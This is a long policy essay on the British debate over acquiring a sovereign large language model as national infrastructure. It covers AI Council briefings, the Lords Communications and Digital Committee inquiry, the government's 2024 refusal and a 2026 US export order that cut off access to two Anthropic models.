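# The proposal for a sovereign UK large language model as national infrastructure

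## How the idea of a British national model arose, 2022 to 2023

The proposal for a sovereign UK large language model is that Britain should acquire an AI system of the kind behind ChatGPT that it controls and that no overseas technology firm can withdraw or alter. The proposal reached Parliament in February 2024, when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) recommended that ministers look into acquiring one. By then, some advocates had been describing such a model as national infrastructure for more than a year.

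A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of words, it calculates which token (a word, part of a word or a single character) is likely to come next, adds that token to the sequence and repeats. Developers train the model by running enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions improve. A smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, then fits the model to particular tasks. Because LLMs are trained to produce plausible text, which may not be true, they sometimes invent facts and references. Participants in the British debate also often used the broader term "foundation model", which covers LLMs and similar systems for images or sound that other developers can adapt to many purposes.

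Training takes data, compute (chips, data centres and software) and people who know how to combine them. In *Generative AI*, a University of Cambridge policy brief, Glenster and Gilbert (2023) reported that the training text for GPT-3, a model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020, included a 45-terabyte archive of the web, 11,000 books and the whole of Wikipedia. They also reported that a single foundation model needed thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that the market leader, Nvidia, sold for about $10,000 each.

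Developers could rent the chips, but the expense largely explains why a few mostly American firms led in 2023. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT cost $40 million a month to run, or $480 million a year, while OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023. Few investors can cover losses like that. Microsoft, then worth $2.5 trillion, was a major investor in OpenAI, while Google and Meta could pay for their own models. Britain had no technology company of that size. Its venture capital market was $31 billion in 2022, compared with $235 billion in the United States, and its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014.

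### What "sovereign" could mean

People did not always mean the same thing by a "sovereign" model. Some meant one owned by the state, and others meant one made by a British company. A third group would have accepted a model from anyone, including an American firm, provided that it ran on British machines and on terms set by the British government. The matter is still unsettled, and *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of such projects by the American think tank CNAS, concedes that a consensus definition "remains elusive".

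Each arrangement protects against different risks. A state that owns a model need not fear that a supplier will change its terms or sell up, but it must find the money and staff to keep the model current. A British company brings skills and tax revenue, but only until its owners sell it, as DeepMind's did. In *A sovereign AI capability for the UK*, Girolami and Wooldridge (2023) centred their argument on how to stop a foreign firm from buying a successful British one. They concluded that a sovereign capability would need either protection from takeover or a "centre of gravity" in the public sector. British control over somebody else's model can keep sensitive data in the country and the service running, but it does not teach people in Britain how to build the next model.

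Girolami and Wooldridge also ruled out the strictest meaning of "sovereign", under which Britain would control the whole supply chain. Britain has no factory that can make the necessary processors, so any British model would depend on other countries for something. The practical question was which dependence Britain could accept.

### The AI Council's memo and briefing

The case for a national model came to ministers from the AI Council, an independent committee of experts that advised the government. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the council drafted a short memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*. It opened by warning that without action Britain risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies".

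The Council argued that LLMs would soon be important to public services because they could tutor pupils, pull together patient records for doctors and answer citizens' questions about benefits or licences. It also thought they would matter to security. Hostile states were probably already using them for disinformation, it believed, and within two to five years somebody might train them to find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Yet American and Chinese companies were leading the investment, while British start-ups lacked long-term capital and British academics lacked compute. The Council expected this gap to widen. It did not think open-source models would solve the problem, because they trailed the state of the art and would continue to do so.

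The AI Council concluded from this that the country should invest in "a national and sovereign LLM". Such a model would be "a foundational public service and security capability" on which departments and the security services could build. The Council added that spending on research, public procurement and start-ups would "ensure the UK maintains ownership of critical national infrastructure". In British official usage, "critical national infrastructure" means facilities, systems and networks whose loss would seriously harm essential services or national security. Hardly any public service relied on an LLM in December 2022, and Britain had no national model to "maintain" ownership of. The phrase makes sense as a forecast of what LLMs would become, but the Council gave no argument for it.

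If LLMs are important and foreigners make them, Britain needs dependable access to them, but it does not necessarily need to own one. The Council's memo also did not explain why a contract with an ally's company would be insufficient. Despite its much bolder language, the Council formally recommended only that the government examine the options for a national capability, work out the risks of doing nothing and draw up a plan. It did not estimate the cost. It was more definite about who should benefit, proposing public-sector programmes developed with AI companies that were "British founded, headquartered and owned". Marc Warner, one of the five members who prepared the Council's next paper, was chief executive of Faculty, a British company in that line of business, which is relevant to weighing the advice.

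That next paper, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), appeared in April. A group under Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had spent the intervening months consulting researchers and companies, and the emphasis had shifted. Where the memo had asked for a national LLM, the briefing asked for "national capability", and it listed seven functions which that capability should perform:

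- scrutinise: test rigorously what foundation models can and cannot do;
- steward: establish standards and protocols for responsible development;
- grow: build up British firms through public procurement and partnerships;
- promote: encourage adoption where society needs it, with the public sector as an early customer;
- innovate: provide an infrastructure for open research that academics, businesses and government can share;
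- collaborate: work with other countries so that British money goes further;
- secure: make sure that Britain has the advanced AI its national security requires.

Most of these do not require Britain to own a model. A government can test, regulate, buy and encourage the use of systems that others have made. The AI Council more or less acknowledged this when it adopted the formula "own, access, collaborate" from the government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy, which lets ministers decide case by case whether to own a technology, secure access to it through private partners or develop it with allies. The briefing gave only one figure for the cost of a model, $5 million to $12 million to train GPT-3. That system was nearly three years old, and the figure left out maintenance.

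An annex moved further from the original idea by proposing an AI "proving ground" modelled on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States set up in 1915 because it feared it was losing its lead in aviation to the European powers. By the Second World War, NACA was testing each new American aircraft in wind tunnels and in flight before it entered service, and helping manufacturers fix faults found in use. Its engineers contributed to the wing of the P-51 Mustang and to the first aircraft to break the sound barrier in level flight, and the organisation later became the core of NASA. The Council noted that NACA's laboratory tested aircraft that industry had built, rather than building its own. A British proving ground would do the same with AI models, and Britain would gain influence by knowing more about them than anyone else. The precedent is attractive,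 but imperfect for a country worried about dependence, since the aircraft NACA tested came largely from American factories.

### Blair, Hague and the taskforce

The idea gained better-known supporters between the Council's two papers. In February 2023, Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published *A New National Purpose*, a plan for science and technology (Blair and Hague, 2023). They argued that general-purpose AI would soon underlie the whole of society and the economy, so depending entirely on outside providers would endanger national security and competitiveness. They thought there might be "only a few months" in which policy could still help British firms and the public sector catch up.

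Blair and Hague's remedy drew on two senses of sovereignty. The government should first procure systems from a consortium of domestic AI firms, which had the technical expertise. At the same time, it should start an elite public research laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, so that the state would own and understand some of the technology. Part of the nation's supercomputing should be set aside for training sovereign LLMs for public services. In the longer term, they wanted Britain to manage compute, "and even general-purpose AI", as utilities comparable to water or energy. The Council's infrastructure claim was about who owned the asset, whereas theirs was about a service that everyone uses and that the state therefore takes care to supply.

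According to the report, Britain contributed only 1.3 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. Blair and Hague also noted that the leading companies were spending billions of dollars on their systems, but gave no cost for the British programme when they proposed it. A few months was also very little time to found a laboratory, let alone catch up with OpenAI.

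On 24 April 2023, the UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. The taskforce would invest the £100 million in infrastructure for foundation models and in public procurement, to build Britain's "'sovereign' national capabilities" for the benefit of public services. The first pilots were due within six months. The funding was in addition to about £900 million for a new supercomputer and a shared computing resource for AI research.

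Ministers said they had modelled the body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of Covid-19 vaccines. Blair and Hague had praised the same precedent for its speed and its exemption from normal Whitehall procedure. But the Vaccine Taskforce bought vaccines that companies were developing, committing public money in advance and backing several because some would fail. It is therefore a suitable template for a government that wants to commission a model or buy several, but of little use to one that wants to build its own. The announcement contained no promise that the taskforce would build an LLM, and it emphasised safety from the start, with Donelan calling the safety and reliability of these systems "the greatest capability we can develop".

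Over the following months, AI safety displaced the body's other aims. By October 2023 the body had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Glenster and Gilbert described safety as its focus. On 2 November, during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government presented the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, whose main job was to test advanced models made by private companies. The institute was closer to the Council's proving ground than to its national LLM. Three months later, the Communications and Digital Committee complained that the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow idea of safety.

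### Build, adapt or buy

While the taskforce was still defining its purpose, two scientists worked out what a sovereign model would involve. Mark Girolami was chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Michael Wooldridge, professor of computer science at Oxford, directed a programme at the institute and later served as specialist adviser to the Lords inquiry. Their July 2023 editorial set out three options.

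The most ambitious option was to build a British equivalent of ChatGPT from scratch. Girolami and Wooldridge reckoned that this would need about 100 highly paid researchers and developers. Recruiting them would take the government at least a year, and more probably two or three. Computers would take 6 to 18 months to arrive, even with unlimited funds. Obtaining suitable data and clearing it with defence and security partners would take at least a year. The training run would then last months and might fail. Some of this work could proceed in parallel, so they gave 18 months as the minimum and thought a much longer wait likely, at a cost beyond the taskforce's £100 million. The model might also be well behind the state of the art. They did not dismiss the option, because even a disappointing project would leave the country with people who knew how to do the work.

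A more modest course was to adapt existing software. A trusted company would supply the code and train a model to a British specification, in secure British data centres, on data the government provided. Britain would license the code rather than own it. Girolami and Wooldridge thought this could probably be done within the £100 million. They expected the main difficulty to be the negotiation, in which the government would have to refuse any deal that put British data in foreign data centres. The last course was to license a finished product. Departments would get polished, up-to-date tools at low risk, but Britain would learn little and have no say in how the supplier developed the software. Girolami and Wooldridge doubted that this would count as sovereign at all.

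The sharpest dissent came from Cambridge in October, when Glenster and Gilbert judged it "unrealistic" for Britain to aspire to lead the world in developing foundation models. The new supercomputer would not be running until 2026, and none of the three big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had a GPU cluster in the country. British venture capitalists gave a start-up about £1 million for a first product and more once it had customers, which was no use to a company whose first product needed very expensive computing. Lawrence, who had led the Council's briefing six months before, signed the foreword to their paper with two other professors. The foreword favoured supporting start-ups that applied foundation models over spending public money on building new ones.

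Their second argument, which would hold even if the money were found, was that models might become a cheap commodity. Most developers had trained their models on the same public data, so none had much of a lasting advantage, and Meta had just released Llama 2, a capable model that businesses could run and adapt without paying to train their own. In their view, the productivity gains would go to countries that used models well, and Britain would do better to spread the tools and know-how through its economy, give firms tax incentives to adopt them and press the cloud companies to install GPUs in Britain.

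This is a persuasive argument against entering a commercial race with OpenAI and Google, but it is weaker against the worry about dependence, which parts of the brief support. Glenster and Gilbert also thought it likely that a few dominant providers would emerge and then raise their prices. That is hard to reconcile with cheap commodity models, and it is what a dependent customer has reason to fear. They also held that bodies such as the NHS could not lawfully send sensitive data to computers abroad. This is a reason to run models in Britain under British control, whoever makes them, but a licensed model in a British data centre would meet that need without any claim to world leadership.

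## The Lords inquiry: the evidence and the recommendation

The Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston, opened its inquiry, *Large language models* (2023), on 7 July 2023 and published its report on 2 February 2024. It examined how LLMs would develop over the next three years and what Britain should do about them. Members questioned 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, met small and medium-sized businesses, and visited Google and UCL Business, which commercialises research from University College London. The committee gave a national model only twelve paragraphs of the report, HL Paper 54, under the heading "The case for sovereign capabilities", and rather more space to copyright, regulation and security.

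The committee also published transcripts of its hearings, each titled *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The sovereign model usually came up during discussions of other topics, such as open models or public data, and few witnesses spoke about it for more than a minute or two.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, gave the most concrete example at the committee's first hearing, on 12 September 2023. If officials wanted to run sensitive taxpayer data through an advanced LLM, they could either send it over the internet to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or use a system that the British government controls. Hogarth presented this as a drawback of closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. The government could address this concern about where data goes by running any good enough model on its own machines.

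Wendy Hall, professor of computer science at Southampton and a former member of the AI Council, made a broader argument to the committee on 17 October. She said Britain had "missed cloud". Because it had no sovereign cloud computing, its security agencies and health service had to buy from American companies, and she said the same would happen with generative AI unless the government acted. Hall asked whether that was a problem but did not answer, saying she had hoped the taskforce would. Her comparison illustrates how inaction leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers, but it is weaker evidence of harm, because she gave no case of an American cloud company cutting off a British public body or exploiting its position.

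Hall also told members that ministers had set up the taskforce to consider whether Britain should develop its own LLM capability, but that it had "gone off on safety". She thought the safety work worthwhile and did not want the taskforce to broaden its remit again, but she wanted a new advisory council to hold the government to its wider AI strategy. Hogarth had described the same change to the committee as "a sequencing challenge", with national security risks first and opportunities afterwards, so by either account the taskforce had yet to address the question of a sovereign model.

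Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company that released open models, spoke of "strategic independence". He said an organisation could hand its data to a company on the other side of the world and give up control of the system, or it could build on an open model and keep control of both. Brooks had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he also had evidence for it. A week earlier, researchers funded by the government of Abu Dhabi had released an open model that rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Stability AI had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 within days of its release, and for part of August the result was the best-performing open model in the world.

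Two developers disagreed about how much an organisation gains by having its own copy of a model. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, complained to the committee on 21 November that businesses were entrusting critical operations to technology that they could never run on their own premises or examine. Zoubin Ghahramani, vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, cautioned that somebody who knew the value of every one of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters would still not know how the finished product affected its users. Both points are sound. A government with its own copy of a model can keep it running if the supplier withdraws, but it must still test the model's behaviour as it would test a rented one.

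Muffy Calder, a computer scientist and vice-principal at the University of Glasgow, told the committee that Britain had "fabulous resources" in health records, official statistics, maps and environmental collections, but no clear way of valuing them or of deciding across government which relationships to build. She wanted ministers to settle who could use the data and who could use the models trained on it. When asked about a sovereign model, she said Britain should think of several, each suited to a different dataset. On this view, the scarce national asset is the data, and a single national LLM is not obviously the best way to use it.

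Jeremy Silver, chief executive of Digital Catapult, a publicly funded body that helps businesses adopt new technology, said Norway was building its own LLM because American developers had captured too little Norwegian writing. The first version had used all of the country's academic computing capacity for three months. Britain does not have this reason to build one, since the leading models already work best in English. Hall replied that she could think of other reasons for a British model, but the conversation moved on before she listed them.

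### Three options for a government model

The committee considered three ways of acquiring an in-house model for government and public bodies. These options closely match those that Girolami and Wooldridge had published in July 2023. Wooldridge was the inquiry's specialist adviser.

The committee judged buying an off-the-shelf commercial model "too risky", although it would be quick and cheap. It objected that the government would have too little oversight of how the supplier ran the model, set its safeguards, reduced bias and protected private data. The government would also become strategically dependent on the supplier and could not easily replace the model if the company cut off access or changed its terms.

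Building a model from scratch would give the government more control, but the members expected it to require a "high-risk, high-tech and expensive" research effort that the government might be poorly suited to run. They cited the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which had criticised earlier government digital projects. Hogarth's account of recruitment supports this doubt. When he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one researcher with a background in machine learning. Eleven weeks later he had hired ten specialists, although private companies offered ten times the pay. Girolami and Wooldridge had estimated that a British ChatGPT would need about 100.

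The committee preferred that the government commission a model, an approach close to Girolami and Wooldridge's middle option. An outside developer would build the model and license it to the government, which would set the safety and ethical standards and run it on its own secure systems. Departments could fine-tune smaller models on top of it for their own work, and officials could use it to test new safety or regulatory features.

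That layered design was technically reasonable. Ghahramani had told the committee that Google fine-tuned its general models for specialist work, and that its medical model could answer questions at the level of American expert qualifications. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist, was less hopeful about using such systems in British public services. He told the committee on 19 September that DeepMind had set out to transform the NHS with AI but ended up with a task-management app for clinicians, because the health service's computer systems were not good enough for anything more advanced.

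Commissioning deals well with Hogarth's taxpayer data, which would never leave government machines, but less convincingly with dependence. The committee did not say the developer had to be British, and Britain had few candidates. Benaich reported that over about four years investors had put $6 billion into generative AI companies in San Francisco, compared with about $365 million in London. If an American company won the contract, the government could keep running its copy but would need that company, or another like it, to supply a successor. The committee did not discuss how long the licence should last, who would own the improvements that departments made, or what would happen if a foreign firm bought the developer, which had been Girolami and Wooldridge's main worry. Members also did not ask Ghahramani or Andrulis, whose companies might have bid for such a contract, whether they would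 accept the terms.

Hogarth had raised a further option at the committee's first hearing, which was to adapt an open model of the previous generation. Baroness Stowell had asked him whether there would ever be a British sovereign LLM. He replied that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train, and that the question was whether this was a better use of taxpayers' money than adapting an existing one. He had not made up his mind and saw no need to hurry.

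The committee did not list adapting an open model as a separate option, although a commissioned developer could presumably have worked that way. The omission matters because an adapted open model offers much of what the committee wanted. The government could run it on secure machines, fine-tune it for departments and keep it whatever the original developer did next. But officials would inherit Meta's or Abu Dhabi's decisions about training data, and Brooks conceded that when one organisation trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, it may be unclear who should deal with a given risk. Even so, an adapted open model was the natural benchmark for judging whether a purpose-built one would be worth the extra money.

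Neil Lawrence, who had led the AI Council's work on foundation models, told the committee that he had first advised the government to turn to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, above all Canada, because the United States could ignore Britain or Canada alone but would find it harder to ignore both. He also feared that leaving AI to the large technology companies would amount to "autocracy by the back door". Lawrence was speaking about defence and AI policy generally, and the committee did not consider a jointly owned model.

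### A facility for researchers and firms

The committee considered a facility that people outside government could use, as well as an in-house model. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes wider access to data, said in written evidence that sovereign capabilities could support research and innovation more broadly. The committee considered this alongside the AI Council's plan for a "proving ground".

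Calder made the fullest case for such a facility. She told the committee that universities had the people for most AI research, but some work on LLMs needed far more computing power than they had. Academics also struggled to predict their needs when they applied for grants, because the field would have changed by the time the work began. She therefore wanted a national resource open to universities and industry, with clear rules for fair access. Silver warned from experience that small firms had never managed to get access to earlier publicly funded supercomputers, although supporters had expected them to benefit.

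A shared facility would relieve a different shortage from the one an in-house model addresses. It would give British researchers practice in training and testing models, and it would stay useful whichever company's model proved best, but it would not supply government departments with a chatbot. The committee suggested that the government "might" provide a shared facility for work on national priorities. Elsewhere in the same chapter it was firmer, calling on DSIT and the main research funding agency to guarantee researchers and smaller businesses fair access to advanced computing.

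### What a model would cost

The committee took its cost figures from written evidence by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch put the cost of building and maintaining LLM infrastructure at $300 million to $600 million. Renting enough cloud computing to train a single model might cost $40 million to $100 million. The committee added in a footnote that these figures were indicative and that renting computing at that scale might not be feasible. The difficulty was acute in Britain, where the big cloud companies had no GPU clusters.

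The larger sum pays for equipment that could train one model after another, whereas the smaller one pays for a single training run. The cost of a run excludes staff, data preparation, a developer's licence fee, the daily cost of serving departments and the next model. Girolami and Wooldridge thought a commissioned model could probably be delivered within £100 million. A training run at the top of Epoch's range, $100 million (about £80 million at the exchange rate of the time), would have used most of that. The committee said that value for money would be "key", but it did not estimate the cost of its preferred option.

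Hogarth also told the committee that developers would have billion-dollar computing clusters within a year, so staying at the frontier would become much more expensive. Matching older models, however, was becoming cheap. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it had the only model of that size, but by September 2023 Hogarth thought there were more than a hundred. He expected about ten on the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2024. Written evidence from the Royal Statistical Society supported the view that cheaper models might become more capable.

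All this favours a government that waits or settles for a model below the frontier. A smaller model would save money, but Ghahramani told the committee that smaller models tended to invent facts a little more often than larger ones.

### Reliability and critical infrastructure

The committee concluded that a sovereign capability "could deliver substantial value" if problems of reliability, ethics, security and interpretability were resolved. Phil Blunsom, a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells LLMs, had raised the problem of reliability with the committee on 19 September. He said people easily misjudge these systems because a program that converses like a human seems to reason like one. He wanted heavy regulation wherever a model's output would affect somebody's life, as in medicine or law. Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at Berkeley, added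 that OpenAI itself told customers not to use its systems for high-stakes purposes.

A sovereign model would still sometimes invent facts, though officials could test it more freely and decide where to allow its use. The committee therefore asked for high ethical standards whoever built the model. It also noted a suggestion from the Committee on Standards in Public Life that Britain could learn from Canada, where public bodies must carry out an ethics assessment before they automate decisions.

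In paragraph 105 the committee wrote that it was "too early" to consider LLMs for high-stakes uses such as critical national infrastructure or the legal system. Zoë Webster, director of data and AI at BT, which provides much of Britain's telecommunications infrastructure, told the committee that the company was already testing LLMs as aids to writing software. An employee checked the code before BT used it, and the company used LLMs only to support human decisions.

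Paragraph 105 is also the closest the committee came, in its case for a sovereign model, to the AI Council's claim that an LLM was itself critical national infrastructure, but the committee did not adopt that claim. In this part of the report, "infrastructure" meant the computing power needed to train a model, the secure government systems that would host it, or essential services from which the members wanted to keep LLMs away for the time being. Their list of what Britain needed to exploit the technology included "infrastructure (notably compute)" and "innovative public sector use (for sovereign capabilities)" as separate items. Their chapter on risk treated infrastructure as a possible target for attackers, who could use LLMs to spread malicious software through essential systems.

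Brooks told the committee that it could bet on language models "becoming critical infrastructure over the coming years". He concluded that outsiders should be able to inspect the models and that two or three companies should not control them all. That is an argument for open models and does not require a national one. The committee based its own case on usefulness to public services and on the danger of becoming "strategically dependent on a small number of overseas tech firms". That case does not require language models to be infrastructure, because dependence on a supplier can harm a customer even when the product is not infrastructure.

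### The minister's answer and the recommendation

By the final day of hearings, 28 November, the members had a fairly definite proposal in mind. Baroness Stowell asked Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, whether the government was looking into commissioning a model for use with public datasets, so that the data would not have to go to an international company. Camrose said the government saw the advantages of a sovereign LLM "in principle" but would wait for evidence before deciding whether to acquire one or use other people's.

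Camrose said that investing in sovereign compute kept open the option of building a sovereign model later. The government had just added £500 million to the £900 million it had already committed. Compute is necessary to train and run a model, but Girolami and Wooldridge had expected recruiting a team to take longer than getting the computers delivered, so a government that bought only compute would still be starting late. The compute would also be sovereign only in a limited sense. When Baroness Harding asked about chips, Camrose said that a British semiconductor factory would cost tens of billions of pounds and might well fail.

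Pressed on when he might decide, the minister said it depended on the models that would appear over the following year, which sectors they could help and whether there were uses that suppliers were not serving "on favourable commercial terms elsewhere". These are a careful buyer's criteria, but they give little weight to the committee's concern about dependence, because a supplier may offer excellent terms only until its customers depend on it.

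The committee recommended that ministers look into "the options for and feasibility of acquiring a sovereign LLM capability". It added that no option was free of risk, that commissioning outside developers "might work best", and that any public sector system would have to meet the highest ethical and security standards. The executive summary uses "developing" where the recommendation uses "acquiring", which may have led some readers to think the committee wanted the state to build a model. The committee did not ask the government to build or buy one, and it set no budget or deadline. A feasibility study would have satisfied the recommendation in full, even if it advised against a national LLM.

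## The government's refusal in 2024, and whether a model is like infrastructure

The government turned down a sovereign model in three sentences of its formal response to the committee, which Donelan (2024) sent on 17 April 2024. She wrote that the market for LLM tools was immature and changing very fast, so developing a national model was "not suitable" for the time being and might not be possible. The government would work on improving open-access models for its own use. It would also keep monitoring the market and the need for a national model, taking into account the "not insignificant" cost of the infrastructure to sustain one.

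A fast-changing market is a good reason to avoid a long contract or an expensive training run, but a weaker reason to avoid a feasibility study, which was all the committee had asked for. Donelan did not mention that her officials had carried one out. Other governments were more hopeful. By June 2026 Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, could name seven countries that were investing in their own models, including Switzerland and Singapore, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

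Donelan was also answering a slightly different proposal from the one the committee had made. Her department reprinted the committee's executive summary, which referred to "developing" a capability, and replied in the same terms. But the recommendation referred to acquiring one, and the members had already warned that building from scratch would be risky and expensive. The committee's preferred option, a commissioned model, would also have to be developed by someone, so the refusal probably covered it. The refusal did not obviously cover a licensed model on government machines, and the government's promise to improve open-access models was close to Ian Hogarth's idea of adapting an existing open model. If British control over the running of a model is enough to make it "sovereign", ministers had accepted part of the proposal while rejecting it by name.

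The objection about cost is hard to assess because Donelan gave no figure. Elsewhere in the response she listed £1.5 billion that the government had committed to compute during 2023. This would pay for an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh and the AI Research Resource, which included two new machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The highest estimate the committee had received for LLM infrastructure, $600 million, was about a third of that sum. So there was money for computers, but ministers had promised them to researchers and businesses, and work on a government model would have had to compete with theirs for computing time.

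The committee did not contest the refusal. On 2 May 2024, when the response became public, Stowell (2024) wrote back mainly about copyright, calling the government's record on it "inadequate and deteriorating". She also wanted ministers to make competition an explicit policy aim, to guard against regulatory capture (the risk that officials come to serve the companies they oversee) and to say whether gaps in university funding left research open to foreign influence. She welcomed the plans to expand compute. Neither her letter nor the reply that Donelan (2024) sent on 16 May mentions a sovereign LLM. The press notice accompanying her letter, the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, quoted only her remarks on copyright. The members may have thought copyright more urgent, but their silence meant that nobody in government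 had to defend the refusal.

### The Lords debate of November 2024

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and soon cancelled the Edinburgh exascale supercomputer, which would have performed at least a billion billion calculations a second. Lord Waldegrave, a former science minister, told the Lords on 31 October that the stated reason was a lack of proper funding and that the project was under review, according to Hansard's *Science and Technology* (2024). Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that five peers complained about the decision when the Lords debated the committee's report on 21 November. Baroness Wheatcroft, a member of the committee, said the Edinburgh machine would have been 50 times more powerful than the existing AI resource.

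Baroness Stowell opened the debate without mentioning a sovereign model, which other speakers raised after her. She named competition, regulation and copyright as the report's most pertinent findings. She also said that no government should "pick winners", a principle that is hard to reconcile with commissioning a national LLM from one developer.

Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it reported, asked whether Britain had "already missed the boat on the frontier of LLMs". He said that most of the activity was in the United States, that Britain was short of compute, energy and investment, and that Brexit had limited its access to markets. He thought the country might do better to build on existing models, open or closed, and use its public data to make trusted tools for health, education and culture. He also agreed with the committee that ministers should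 explore a sovereign capability for the public sector. These views are compatible as long as a "sovereign" capability can use models developed abroad.

Wheatcroft also spoke of missing the boat, but thought it carried particular risks for the state, which could end up relying on data from elsewhere to provide essential services. She asked whether there might be "some middle way". She also pointed out that the new fiscal rules let the chancellor borrow for important infrastructure projects, and asked whether compute would count. Her question was about compute, not a model, but it was the most practical use of the word "infrastructure" in the debate because the label could affect how the Treasury paid for something.

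The most detailed proposal came from Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford machine-learning specialist who sits as an independent peer. He wanted the government to back British companies that worked with medium-sized models and to give them privileged access to public data. In the debate on 31 October he had said it would be "pointless, because of the prohibitive costs," to compete with the big American companies in training models on the scale of GPT-4 or Gemini. The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"* presented this as an attack on the committee's plan. Tarassenko had mentioned the committee's report, but the committee had not proposed competing with OpenAI and Google.

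Three weeks later he had a plan for one sector, healthcare, which he now called a "sovereign AI capability". The NHS provides most of the healthcare for 98 per cent of the population, and he argued that this makes its records the most comprehensive large health dataset in the world. He proposed training a group of medium-sized models on linked and de-identified records, including laboratory results, scans, pathology images, discharge summaries and what happened to the patients afterwards. A model trained on both pathology images and CT scans could learn how a disease visible under the microscope appears on a scan. Medical textbooks and research papers would supplement the records.

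Tarassenko's example was DrugGPT, a system then in development. A patient sees her GP with an autoimmune disease that is hard to diagnose. From her symptoms, test results and medical record, the system suggests a diagnosis, a drug and a dose, and warns of interactions with medicines she already takes, but the doctor still decides. NHS staff would use such models for free, while academics and companies would pay according to a tariff. The income would support the laboratory and the teams that prepare the data, and any surplus would go to hospitals and GP practices in proportion to the data they had supplied. He expected the scheme to pay for itself within five years.

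The plan has the advantage of starting from something Britain has and others lack. But Tarassenko gave no figure for the initial investment or the expected income, and he did not explain why the models should be trained from scratch on NHS data when Google had done well by fine-tuning a general model for medicine. Getting hospitals to use the models might be harder than training them. In the October debate, Lord Markham, a former health minister, had repeated a joke that "the NHS has more pilots than British Airways", meaning that it tries out plenty of technology but fails to spread it.

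Lord Vallance, the science minister, was friendly but committed the government to nothing. He said Tarassenko had rightly identified the importance of building large models on trusted data. On sovereign LLMs, he called Tarassenko and Wheatcroft's point about the opportunity to build new models from British data "a crucial one" but did not elaborate. He did not answer the question about borrowing. He was more specific about Edinburgh, warning peers not to confuse exascale computing with the kind that AI needs. He said the Bristol and Cambridge machines would increase the country's AI capacity thirtyfold when both were fully running in 2025, and a forthcoming action plan would deal with the rest.

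### Testing the comparison

Nobody in the debate examined the AI Council's older claim that an LLM is itself critical national infrastructure. That claim justifies a state-controlled model only if essential services depend on the model and would have no ready substitute if the supply stopped. The model must also last long enough to repay the public money spent on it, and state control must protect the supply better than contracts, regulation or a choice of suppliers.

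Hardly any essential service depended on an LLM in 2024, and the committee thought it too early to use one where the stakes were high. Lord Kamall, another of its members, warned the House in November that bad automated decisions in healthcare could cost lives. The best counterargument is that a country has to plan its infrastructure before it depends on it. Dependence can build up through many purchases that are each too small for Parliament to notice. By June 2026 a peer was asking ministers whether growing reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The Council's forecast may therefore prove right, but it concerns LLMs in general. A clinic that uses an LLM to summarise patients' notes needs the model to be competent and reliably available, but not national, just as it needs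 electricity but not from a particular power station.

Substitutes are also much easier to find for a model than for a water supply. A department that loses its model can send the same text to a different one, whereas a town whose reservoir fails cannot quickly connect to another. Hogarth's evidence suggested that there were already plenty of models to choose from below the frontier. Switching models takes less time than building a reservoir, although staff must adjust their instructions, repeat any fine-tuning and test the results.

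An American export order in June 2026 showed how suddenly users can lose access to a model. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, citing national security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everybody because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A peer told the Lords that the company had been given less than 90 minutes. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Fable was available again worldwide.

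Both sides can use this episode. It proved that an ally could cut off a leading model almost without warning, for reasons unrelated to the customer. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that all the company's other models would keep working, so most users immediately had a somewhat weaker substitute. Mythos 5 is the harder case. The company supplied it to selected organisations for cyber defence and considered it better than any other model at finding flaws in software. Some American organisations got it back first, after their government gave approval on 26 June. For work at the limit of what AI can do, then, there may be no substitute, and Americans may be served before anyone else. But a British model would have filled that gap only if it had matched Mythos, and the sums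 discussed in the Lords inquiry would not have paid for one that did.

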